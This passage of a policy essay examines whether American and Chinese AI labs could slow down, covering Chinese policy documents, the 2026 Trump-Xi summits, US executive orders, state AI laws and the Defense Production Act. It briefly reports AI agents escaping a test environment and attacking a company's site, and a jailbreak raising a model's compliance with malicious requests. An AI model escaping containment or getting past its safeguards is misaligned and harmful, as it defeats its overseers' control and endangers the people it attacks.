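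Amodei fears that losing would leave the world with a state that can watch and control its whole population without human enforcers, and that might use the same systems to conquer others. He is not confident that nuclear weapons would still deter an attack, because a powerful AI might find ways to locate submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he should ask whether a government is aggressive, since one can be autocratic at home without threatening other countries. This is a fair criticism of arguments that move straight from Chinese censorship to an American defeat. Anthropic can partly answer it, because its paper also cites Chinese hacking of foreign governments and companies, and the Chinese army's plans to use AI.

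A more basic objection is that an AI nobody controls does not serve the country that built it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with methods like today's. If that is right, it does not matter which country builds it first. Other estimates are lower but still high. Franzen reports, for example, that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%.

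Defenders of racing can answer that a slowdown does not remove this danger if a less careful rival builds the same system. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the first superintelligent system decides the outcome. An American lab has a 10% chance of losing control of it when working at full speed and a 5% chance when working carefully, while a Chinese lab has a 20% chance. If the slowdown gives the Chinese lab a probability *q* of getting there first, the total risk is 5% + 15% × *q*. This is below 10% only if *q* is less than one in three, so a slowdown could reduce the danger if the American lead was safe but increase it if a Chinese victory became likely. The calculation leaves out any other harm from a Chinese victory.

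The answer depends heavily on the assumption that Chinese labs are much less careful. Anthropic offers some evidence for it. In 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any results from safety evaluations. In a US government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These results mainly concern misuse by people, so they are weak evidence of whether a Chinese lab would be more likely to lose control of a system much more capable than R1.

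This argument is also hard for a government to use to override a lab, because it favors an American system on the grounds that American labs take more care. If the government forces a lab to give up its safety checks, the risk from an American system may rise from 10% toward the 20% for a Chinese system, which would remove much of the reason for wanting the American lab to win.

Triolo and Anthropic both think that a close race is bad for safety, but they draw opposite conclusions. Anthropic wants a long American lead and thinks China would be more willing to cooperate if it were far behind. Triolo thinks the effort to hold China back has prevented cooperation on safety, and wants the two governments to start talking directly about advanced AI. He quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". A long lead gives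 a lab more room for caution only if the government lets the lab use it. An official who wants to keep every month of the lead will object to giving up any of it, whether the lead is eight months or 24.

### Whether a government can speed a lab up

People who want the United States to race usually take the fifth premise for granted. Triolo wrote in 2025 that the Trump administration was working closely with leading developers to ensure that the government could take control as human-level AI approached. But a government could take control of a lab without improving its research. In his Council on Foreign Relations essay *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal notes that the ability to develop new models and the understanding of those models' strengths and weaknesses lie mainly inside the frontier labs. He warns that a government that oversteps with the labs would slow innovation and damage foreign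 trust in American technology.

A government could probably compel a lab to hand over a finished model, because the model already exists and an inspector can see whether the lab has complied. It would have more trouble compelling good research. Officials cannot easily tell whether an experiment failed because the idea was bad or because nobody tried hard, and researchers who object can resign. Automation makes compulsion easier, since a government that controlled the computers and the latest models would need fewer willing people. But as long as AI agents depend on human researchers for the most important choices, forcing an unwilling staff to continue could delay the work more than the slowdown the government wanted to prevent.

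A government could instead give chips, electricity and contracts to a lab that wants to go faster. This is a much more practical way to keep up the national pace than overruling the cautious lab. It works only if another American lab is close to the frontier, but in that case the cautious lab's slowdown does the nation little harm anyway. If no other lab is close, the government has a stronger reason to override the leader, but it also depends more on the cooperation of the people it would be overriding.

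## China's policy and whether Beijing would let its own labs slow down

The claim that China will automate AI research whatever the United States does can mean either that Beijing is pushing its labs to do it, or that the labs want to do it and Beijing is letting them. If Beijing is pushing them, it would probably treat American restraint as a chance to catch up. If it is only letting them proceed, it might still hold them back, either for its own reasons or in exchange for American limits.

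### What the policy documents aim at

In 2017 the Chinese government set out to make the country a global leader in AI by 2030. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, sees the two main policies of summer 2025 as a continuation of that plan. Both mostly promote the use of AI.

In the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks other governments to build data centers, share software and data, and bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools and farms, with the United Nations as the main forum for setting rules. One of the plan's 13 points deals with safety and recommends testing AI systems for risk, regulating them in tiers and preparing for emergencies. The plan does not mention general or superhuman AI, and it proposes no limit on training or on how much research AI may do. Its main aim is adoption, along with influence in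 developing countries, and control is secondary. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) summarizes a further plan for international cooperation, which also concentrates on data, computing power and open-source software.

The main domestic policy followed in August 2025, when China's State Council launched the "AI Plus" initiative in *Opinions of the State Council* (2025). It told ministries and provinces to bring AI into six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The "penetration rate" of AI agents and smart devices should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The State Council did not define this rate, so officials will have some freedom in deciding whether they have met the targets. But these are clearly targets for adoption, and the policy has no similar target for how capable the best model should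 be.

Some passages come closer to automated AI research. The State Council wants new model architectures, more efficient training and very large computing clusters, and it wants AI to speed up scientific discovery. A lab could cite these goals in support of an AI system that designs its own successor. However, the policy names biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G mobile networks as the fields for AI-assisted research. A follow-up policy for manufacturing, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, focuses on putting three to five general-purpose models to work in factories and developing specialized models for each industry.

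In October 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee set the direction of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. It recommended carrying out AI Plus in full, seizing the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications, and strengthening AI governance. It called for "extraordinary measures", its most urgent language, only for a list of technologies that China struggles to make for itself, including computer chips. The plan therefore aims at adoption and at independence from foreign suppliers.

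China's draft export controls of October 2026 cover 23 technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public. These rules would limit the spread of Chinese AI abroad but would not slow its development at home. If anything, they suggest that officials now consider some of it too valuable to export freely.

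### Whether Beijing is racing to general AI

Specialists disagree about how much to infer from documents like these. Those who think Beijing is racing can point to April 2023, when the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, told officials to attach importance to developing general AI. The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI of the kind that already existed. William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and a colleague at CSET argued in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) that China is pursuing general AI by several routes, including AI that learns by acting in the physical world. On this view, the adoption targets are part of the race, because using AI throughout factories and cities would supply experience that a model cannot get from text.

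Other specialists think Beijing puts economic growth and political stability first. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the technology analyst Selina Xu wrote in The New York Times in August 2025 that Silicon Valley had become preoccupied with general AI while China was focusing on using the technology it already had. Brookings's work on China's "multiple AI races" partly supports them. So do the targets in AI Plus, because a government that expected superhuman AI to be decisive within a few years would have little reason to plan the spread of smart devices to 2030.

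I think the second reading fits the published policies better, but those policies have two weaknesses as evidence. Chinese labs have much less computing power than American ones, so Beijing may be emphasizing adoption because it cannot currently win at the frontier, and its priorities could change if Chinese chips improved. A secret program, like the Soviet Union's biological weapons program, would also not appear in a published plan, although satellites would make an AI program harder to hide.

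The second reading is also less reassuring to Washington than it may seem, because Chinese labs have ambitions of their own. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's goal is general AI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a future superintelligence that improves itself, and said that general AI would be only a step toward it. These labs could automate their research even if no official had asked them to. The premise that China will continue regardless can therefore be true even if Beijing is not racing, as long as it lets its companies race.

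Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) that Beijing has tightened its control of AI when it felt confident about the economy and Chinese technology, and loosened it when it felt weak. If this pattern holds, Beijing will be reluctant to restrain its labs while China is well behind, and may be more willing once China has nearly caught up. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks China would cooperate more readily if it were far behind. Both could be right, because Singer and Sheehan were describing rules that Beijing adopts on its own, while Anthropic was predicting how Beijing would bargain. But the pattern is a reason to doubt that a longer American lead would make Chinese labs more careful.

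### The state's hold on the labs

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The service must uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard explains how to test for this. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list. The model must also answer nearly all the questions on a second list, so a company cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

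These rules can delay a release, but they do not apply to a model that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public in mainland China. A lab could therefore let AI systems design, train and test their successors for months without registering any of them. The rules give Beijing much more control over what chatbots say about politics than over recursive self-improvement. In AI Plus, the State Council promised to improve the filing system and guard against the risks of "black-box" models, so it could extend these rules to research.

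Officials also have less formal means of control. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States, partly because they feared travelers might reveal secrets. The Information reported soon afterward that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such limits help keep talent and knowledge in China. They also make it harder for researchers who object to their lab's work to leave for a foreign competitor, as an American researcher could.

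The Chinese government also influences which chips its labs use, and in doing so it has sometimes accepted slower progress. According to a Financial Times report from August 2025, authorities encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing, and DeepSeek had to return to Nvidia chips for training, which delayed the model. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under license, because China was trying to build its own. Bessent has an interest in making American export policy look successful, but his account is consistent with the earlier report. A government that cared only about reaching general AI first would probably want its labs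 to use the best chips they could get.

The state also supplies money. AI Plus calls for more government funding and "patient capital", meaning investors who can wait a long time for a return. In early 2025, state-backed investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). That is much less than the largest American technology companies spend on data centers in a year, and several Chinese labs belong to private companies with plenty of money. Losing the state's favor might hurt a lab more by limiting its access to chips and electricity than by reducing its funding.

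The Chinese government has also shown that it will hold back a successful technology company. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial technology company Ant Group's public offering, which would have been the largest in history, two days before it was due. In 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion for mishandling data. Neither case involved AI safety, and Beijing later eased its campaign against technology companies, partly because the economy was weak. Still, both cases are evidence against the claim that Beijing would never sacrifice growth or innovation for control.

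### Could a Chinese lab slow down on its own?

The 2023 rules don't require a lab to train a larger model or to release one by a certain date. Beijing also has little reason to object if only one lab slows down. China has several labs of similar ability, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, so the country would lose little ground. The government might therefore be much more tolerant of a cautious lab than the lab's customers would be. Zhipu and another lab, MiniMax, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they also have to answer to investors.

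The lab would be in more danger if officials had chosen it as a national champion. The government could then pressure the lab's managers in private or retaliate by giving its chips to a competitor. An American lab can sue the government or appeal to Congress, but a Chinese lab could not expect a court to protect it from a decision by the Party's leaders.

The closest Chinese precedent for a slowdown is Zhipu's signing of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, alongside 15 other companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each company promised to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. A Chinese lab was therefore able to commit publicly, before foreign governments, to stopping under some conditions. But the companies choose their own thresholds, and there is no penalty for breaking the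 commitments. Anthropic's retreat from an earlier pledge shows that such a promise may not hold under competitive pressure.

Chinese scientists have gone further than the labs. In October 2025, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and former Baidu president Ya-Qin Zhang signed an international statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Both work at Tsinghua University, a state institution, so prominent people in China can evidently argue for stopping, but this doesn't show that a company could act on that view.

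If a Chinese lab asked officials for permission to slow down and was refused, outsiders would probably not hear about it, because the Chinese press is less free than the American press to report such disputes. A lack of public reports is therefore even weaker evidence about Chinese labs than about American ones.

A joint slowdown might be easier to arrange in China than in the United States. American labs that agree to hold back together may be breaking antitrust law, whereas Beijing could summon the heads of a handful of companies and tell them all to slow down. It could enforce the order by controlling their access to chips, electricity and licenses, and it could use the same controls to make them speed up. Whether Chinese labs slow down together therefore depends mostly on what the leadership wants.

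### What Xi offered in Washington

Xi Jinping made a three-day state visit to Washington in late September 2026, during a public debate about whether AI development should slow down. The week before, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country saw the other as the problem. Officials from both sides had already discussed AI alongside trade, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

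In his opening remarks on September 24, Xi said China and the United States had the ability and responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) called his tone conciliatory. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted the more cautious Xi with Trump, who wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

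Xi's words are weak evidence that he would slow Chinese labs down. China had used nearly the same phrase in a 2023 proposal on AI governance and had not stopped its labs from trying to catch up. The phrase is also vague, since a lab that no longer had people directing its research could still say its AI systems were under human control as long as an official could switch them off. And a country that is behind gives up little by recommending caution, because the country that is ahead has more to lose if both agree to be cautious and only one does it. An offer to limit Chinese training runs or to let foreigners inspect Chinese data centers would be better evidence.

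### What the incident channel covers

At the summit, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for it. But the Chinese statement kept the term "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Two days later Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, as The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported.

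Bessent said the channel should let either government quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked an American company's site. If they had attacked a Chinese bank or power company instead, Beijing might have suspected a deliberate American attack, and a prompt message from Washington could have helped calm the situation. But the message would work only if Beijing believed it, and a government that really had launched an attack might send the same one.

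The governments left most of the details open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough and what each side would have to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November nobody had announced who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

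Neither agreement limits training, computing power or the automation of research, and neither requires a government to say how far its labs have gone. Under the announced terms, a Chinese or American lab could remove people from its research altogether, and its government would not have to report anything until something went wrong. Some commentators have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963. The hotline agreement did not limit weapons either, but less than two months later the same governments signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, so a modest agreement about communication does not rule out a more ambitious one.

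### Why Trump went no further

Trump said on September 26, the same day he refused to slow American AI down, that he would "rather not integrate" with China because the United States was far ahead. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, quotes him: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

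The American lead is a good reason not to share technology, since joint research would give Chinese labs some of what American labs know. It is a weaker reason to reject limits that each country applies to its own labs. Equal limits would preserve the lead, and neither side would have to show the other how its models work. But the two governments would still need to check compliance, and inspectors in an American data center might learn more than Trump would want. The country that is ahead also has more secrets to protect. Checking by satellite would reduce this problem, but only for limits on the number of chips.

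Trump's refusal also meant that Xi never had to show how much he would accept. If Washington had proposed a mutual limit with inspections, a rejection from Beijing would have given much better evidence to the people who say that China will not stop, while an acceptance would have shown that they were at least partly wrong. Similarly, Truman's advisers assumed in 1950 that the Soviets would build a hydrogen bomb and did not ask Stalin for a ban.

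The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had expected the dialogue there to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. In public, the two presidents repeated their September positions. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

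Afterward, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes beyond Xi and President Biden's 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It suggests that the two governments can agree on human control over a specific decision that neither wants to leave to a machine. They have not tried to apply the idea to AI research, and Bessent presented the military agreement as entirely separate from the competition between the two countries. In the same interview, he said American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

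## What US policy has asked of AI labs since 2025

Trump's public remarks refusing to slow American AI down do not bind labs, but his administration has also put its policy in writing. Five documents from January 2025 to March 2026 matter most to a lab that wants to be careful. None orders labs to work faster. Most are instructions to federal agencies or advice to Congress, so they affect labs indirectly, through government contracts and state laws.

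### The January 2025 order

President Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023) required any company training a very large model, using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, to tell the government, describe how it protected the model from theft, and share the results of its safety tests. The order did not require companies to train more slowly or wait for approval.

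Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It made "global AI dominance" the national policy, told officials to find and undo anything left over from Biden's order that stood in the way of that policy, and gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

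The new order requires nothing of developers, so a lab that had been reporting its test results could stop or continue. Revoking Biden's order removed one way for the government to learn that a lab was training something dangerous, but it lifted no limit on research, because the order had never told labs to go slowly.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. In its introduction, Sacks and two other senior officials wrote that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI and had to win it, as it had won the space race. One of the two, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, called winning "non-negotiable" in a statement released by the White House (2025). In his launch speech, Trump promised to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence" (transcript in Rev, *Trump AI Action Plan*).

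The plan has three pillars. The first is innovation, which covers deregulation, research, and getting companies and agencies to use AI. The second is infrastructure, meaning data centers, chip factories and the electricity to run them. The third is diplomacy and security, which covers selling American AI to allies and keeping advanced chips from adversaries. Almost every recommendation names a federal agency to carry it out.

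The plan calls for the White House to ask businesses which federal rules hold AI back, and for agencies to revise or repeal those rules. It says the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, should review the investigations it opened under Biden to make sure they do not "unduly burden AI innovation". Agencies that fund AI should consider whether a state's rules would waste the money, though the plan also says states may pass "prudent laws". With Biden's order gone, no federal rule limited how a lab trained its models, so hospitals and banks that wanted to use AI had more to gain from deregulation than the labs building it.

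The plan also recommends a good deal of safety research. The White House acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, start a program on interpretability (the study of why a model does what it does), control (keeping a system within limits even if it works against them), and robustness (making a system withstand inputs designed to trick it). The plan gives no budget or deadline for the program.

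The plan justifies paying for this research on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense, where lives are at stake. People who want to pace AI development also start from how poorly models are understood, but they conclude that labs should wait until they understand their models better. The plan calls for the research to go on alongside the race, and nowhere makes the next model depend on the results.

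The plan takes a similar approach to testing. It says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation should evaluate frontier models "in partnership with" their developers for risks such as help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It also says that, because American labs are ahead, these tests are likely to show what adversaries will soon have. It does not say what should happen if a model proves dangerous. Its list of risks also leaves out AI that escapes human control and AI that develops its own successors, although the introduction promises to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks".

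One recommendation in the plan could affect a lab's work directly. It calls for the Pentagon to make agreements with cloud companies and other data center owners for priority access to computing power in a national emergency. The plan does not mention directing anyone's research. The agreements would most likely slow down a lab that rents its chips, because in a war it might have to wait while the military used them.

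The plan doesn't set a pace for labs or specify how much of their research to automate. Its closest statement is that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", but that is a goal for the country, which could still meet it if one lab fell back and another took its place. The automated laboratories it calls for are in fields such as chemistry and biology. It also calls for investment in new approaches that would make AI more capable, without specifying whether people or AI systems should find them. It describes the decision of whether and how to release an open or closed model as "fundamentally up to the developer".

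GRIP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan entitled Winning the Race*, an article for compliance officers, described the plan as a green light for the industry to move as rapidly as it wants. That description is fair, and it means a lab could also move as slowly as it wanted. The pressure came from the speeches, and it was mild, because they only urged labs to press ahead. Trump said that the dangers of AI were "not going to be a reason for retreat from this new frontier", and added that he did want rules, as long as they were smart.

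### The Pentagon's strategy memo

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a strategy memo for turning the military into an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). The memo instructs the military to treat "the risks of not moving fast enough" as greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment", which comes closer to ranking speed above safety than anything in the action plan.

Hegseth addressed the memo to senior Pentagon leaders, the commanders of the combatant commands and the directors of defense agencies, and it binds them but not companies. The sentence is about how quickly the armed forces should adopt AI, not how quickly a lab should train its next model. In the next sentence, Hegseth tells the Pentagon's AI office to measure how fast its main projects deploy AI.

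The word "alignment" is also ambiguous. Among AI researchers, it means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* quotes the sentence to show that the Pentagon now treats safeguards as liabilities. But the memo does not define alignment, and elsewhere it uses "aligned" and "aligns" only for policies that agree with one another. The technical meaning is probably the right one in a memo about AI, but Hegseth may have meant that offices should not wait for everyone to agree.

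Other passages in the memo support Inkstick's criticism under either meaning. The memo lists testing and certification policies among the possible "blockers" to eliminate, and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers in areas such as testing and contracting now counted as operational risks, and that "we are blowing up these barriers". Inkstick goes too far in claiming that success no longer depends on performance, since the memo also orders the military to measure how much each system helps the mission. Still, if the military checks models less thoroughly before using them, it depends more on the developer's own checks.

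The memo affects labs through two contract terms. First, the Pentagon wants to have the latest models running within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". Because the 30 days start at release, a lab that finishes a model in March and tests it until June before releasing it can meet the requirement as easily as a lab that releases its model in March. The slower lab would not be breaking any rule, but it could lose business because the Pentagon may buy from the faster lab during those three months.

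The second term is that every Pentagon contract for AI services should allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, by early July 2026. Defense One (2026) linked this clause to the memo's attack on "utopian idealism" in responsible AI. The clause concerns permitted uses, so it does not require a lab to develop its next model faster.

### The campaign against state AI laws

Because there are few federal rules, most of the laws that give American labs a legal reason for caution come from the states. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. New York's RAISE Act also requires safety plans and reports of serious incidents. Such laws do not limit how fast labs develop AI, but they let a manager tell investors that some safety work is compulsory and that competitors have to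 do it too.

In December 2025 Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), an order against state AI laws he considered excessive. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge such laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order singled out laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state ones. California and New York mainly require disclosure from frontier labs, so their laws were clearly at risk.

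Two Republican members of Congress wrote to the commerce secretary in February about the RAISE Act and Colorado's AI law, according to *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). By June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), only the Justice Department had met its deadline, and Commerce had still not published its list. The Federal Communications Commission's deadline runs from the publication of that list, so it had not started.

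In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, denies that the FTC has this power. By then Colorado had replaced its law with a weaker one, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but Colorado's law was mainly about discrimination, so the change is weak evidence about frontier research.

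An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration also needed Congress. The White House (2026) recommended a federal statute in its National Policy Framework of March 20, 2026. It asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that development crosses state lines and affects national security. It also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to write rules for AI.

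The framework also recommends that states not penalize developers when someone else uses their model to break the law. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital's computers, the state could prosecute the criminal but not fine the lab for the attack. This would weaken one reason to hold back a finished model, but would matter less for research inside the lab, where outsiders cannot yet misuse anything. The framework does not discuss harm that a model causes by acting on its own.

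The framework does give the government some part in safety. It calls for national security agencies to have enough technical expertise to understand frontier models, and to plan for the dangers in consultation with the labs. It also asks Congress to stop federal officials from coercing AI companies over content for partisan or ideological reasons. That would not protect a lab from officials' pressure to develop models faster, because it covers only what models tell people.

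By late November 2026 Congress had not passed any of this. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, began as a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the draft would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks and would bar states from regulating model development for three years. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. Democrats take over the House in January, which makes her version more likely to advance there than the White House's.

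### Whether light rules help a careful lab

Defenders of the administration's approach can argue that it lets labs be as careful as they like. None of these documents sets a minimum speed, and even the June 2026 order on government access to new models called for a voluntary arrangement. Evans and Langworthy argue, in the letter published by Rep. Gabe Evans's office, that general laws already protect consumers from many AI risks. A company can be sued over a dangerous product even if the state has no AI law. However, lawsuits usually come after the harm, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

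Critics answer that the freedom to be careful does little good if competitors can get ahead by skipping safety work. Suppose two labs each train four models a year, and a thorough safety test delays each model by three weeks. A lab that runs the test alone loses 12 weeks a year to the other, but a law requiring both to run it would remove that disadvantage. EPIC criticized the framework more broadly as "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

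The state laws now in force do much less than the law in this example. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the stricter state bills failed and that the modest ones that passed mirror what the industry was already doing. Repealing them would therefore change little at a lab that already tests its models and publishes its safety plans. Critics worry that repeal would make more difference at a lab that does these things only because the law requires it. A permanent ban on state regulation of AI development would matter more than repealing today's laws, because it would also block stricter ones later, when AI systems may be doing most of the research.

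Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to halt dangerous development weakly supports the critics' view. The company reportedly blamed a regulatory climate that put competitiveness first, but it would also have found that explanation convenient if it had wanted to drop the pledge for commercial reasons.

The defenders' argument works best for a lab that is willing to slow down alone, because the administration's framework does nothing to make a joint slowdown easier. In it, the administration asked Congress to consider letting copyright holders bargain together with AI companies "without incurring antitrust liability", but did not suggest the same protection for labs that want to agree on a slower pace.

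## Legal powers to compel a lab, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

No current American law is meant to make a company do research faster. A president who wanted to overrule a cautious lab would have to use laws that Congress passed for other purposes, such as supplying an army or keeping saboteurs out of military computers. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened at a single meeting to use two such laws against Anthropic, and it carried out one of the threats.

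### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed early in the Korean War, originally let the president requisition property and control wages and prices, but those powers lapsed in 1953. The president can still require companies to fill government orders first, allocate materials and facilities, pay companies to expand production, and demand information. Section 708 lets competing companies cooperate for national defense.

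Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them. The administration was still using the Act in October 2026. On October 8 Trump announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Two weeks later he invoked the Act again, according to Jeyaretnam's *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (2026). The refinery money comes under the Act's funding title, which normally expires on the same date as the power to put government orders first, so that power was presumably in force too.

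A president would probably have little trouble arguing that frontier AI matters to national defense. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that administrations of both parties have kept expanding the definition of national defense to subsidize favored industries. It is much less clear what the president could order a lab to do.

A company that receives a priority order from the government must accept it and fill it before other orders. Willful refusal is a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. In March 2020 Trump used this power to make General Motors build ventilators. The company had never built ventilators, but it was already preparing to make them with a partner that had a working design.

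The Commerce Department's rules let a company refuse an order if it does not supply the item or perform the service, if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company makes the item only for its own use and has not sold one for two years. A lab could use the last exception to protect an AI system it keeps for its own research. However, Commerce can set these exceptions aside in some emergencies, and could rewrite them.

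### Why a finished model is easier to order than research

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, wrote that the answer depends on what the government demands, and that the Act's ambiguities "cut both ways". If the Pentagon ordered a copy of a model that a lab already sells, but without the usual limits on how customers may use it, officials could easily check whether the lab had delivered it. The lab's best argument would then be that the limits are part of its regular terms of sale.

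Suppose the Pentagon wants the same model retrained to stop refusing certain requests. The lab could say that it does not offer such a product. The government could reply that the lab clearly has the skills to make one, and could test the retrained model on those requests.

An order to finish the next model in six months instead of twelve would be much harder to enforce, since officials cannot easily tell difficult research from a lack of effort. The government could still argue that the Act covers such an order, because its definition of "services" is broad enough to include developing critical technology. A court might make a lab accept a research contract. But under Commerce's rules, a company must reject an order it cannot fill on time and offer the earliest date it can meet, and the lab would know much more than the Pentagon about how soon it could finish.

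Officials would find it easier to cut short a safety test on a finished model than to remove a rule that people must review each round of research. If a lab normally tests a model for three weeks, an order to deliver it in one week leaves too little time for the test, and officials can write that order without understanding the research. They couldn't use the same kind of order against the review rule, because a round of research has no delivery date to move up.

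The president could use the Act's other powers without telling the lab how to do its work. He could allocate computing power, giving chips to a lab that wants to go faster and leaving a cautious one with fewer. He would have to find that the chips were scarce and essential to national defense before controlling their distribution in the civilian market, and that might well be true. Reallocating chips this way could speed up the country's research, but it would slow the cautious lab even more.

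In 2023, Biden used the government's power to demand information when he required companies to report on very large training runs. Officials could use the same power to learn about dangerous models or to discover a slowdown that a lab had kept quiet, but a demand for information would not make any lab work faster.

### Section 708 and a joint slowdown

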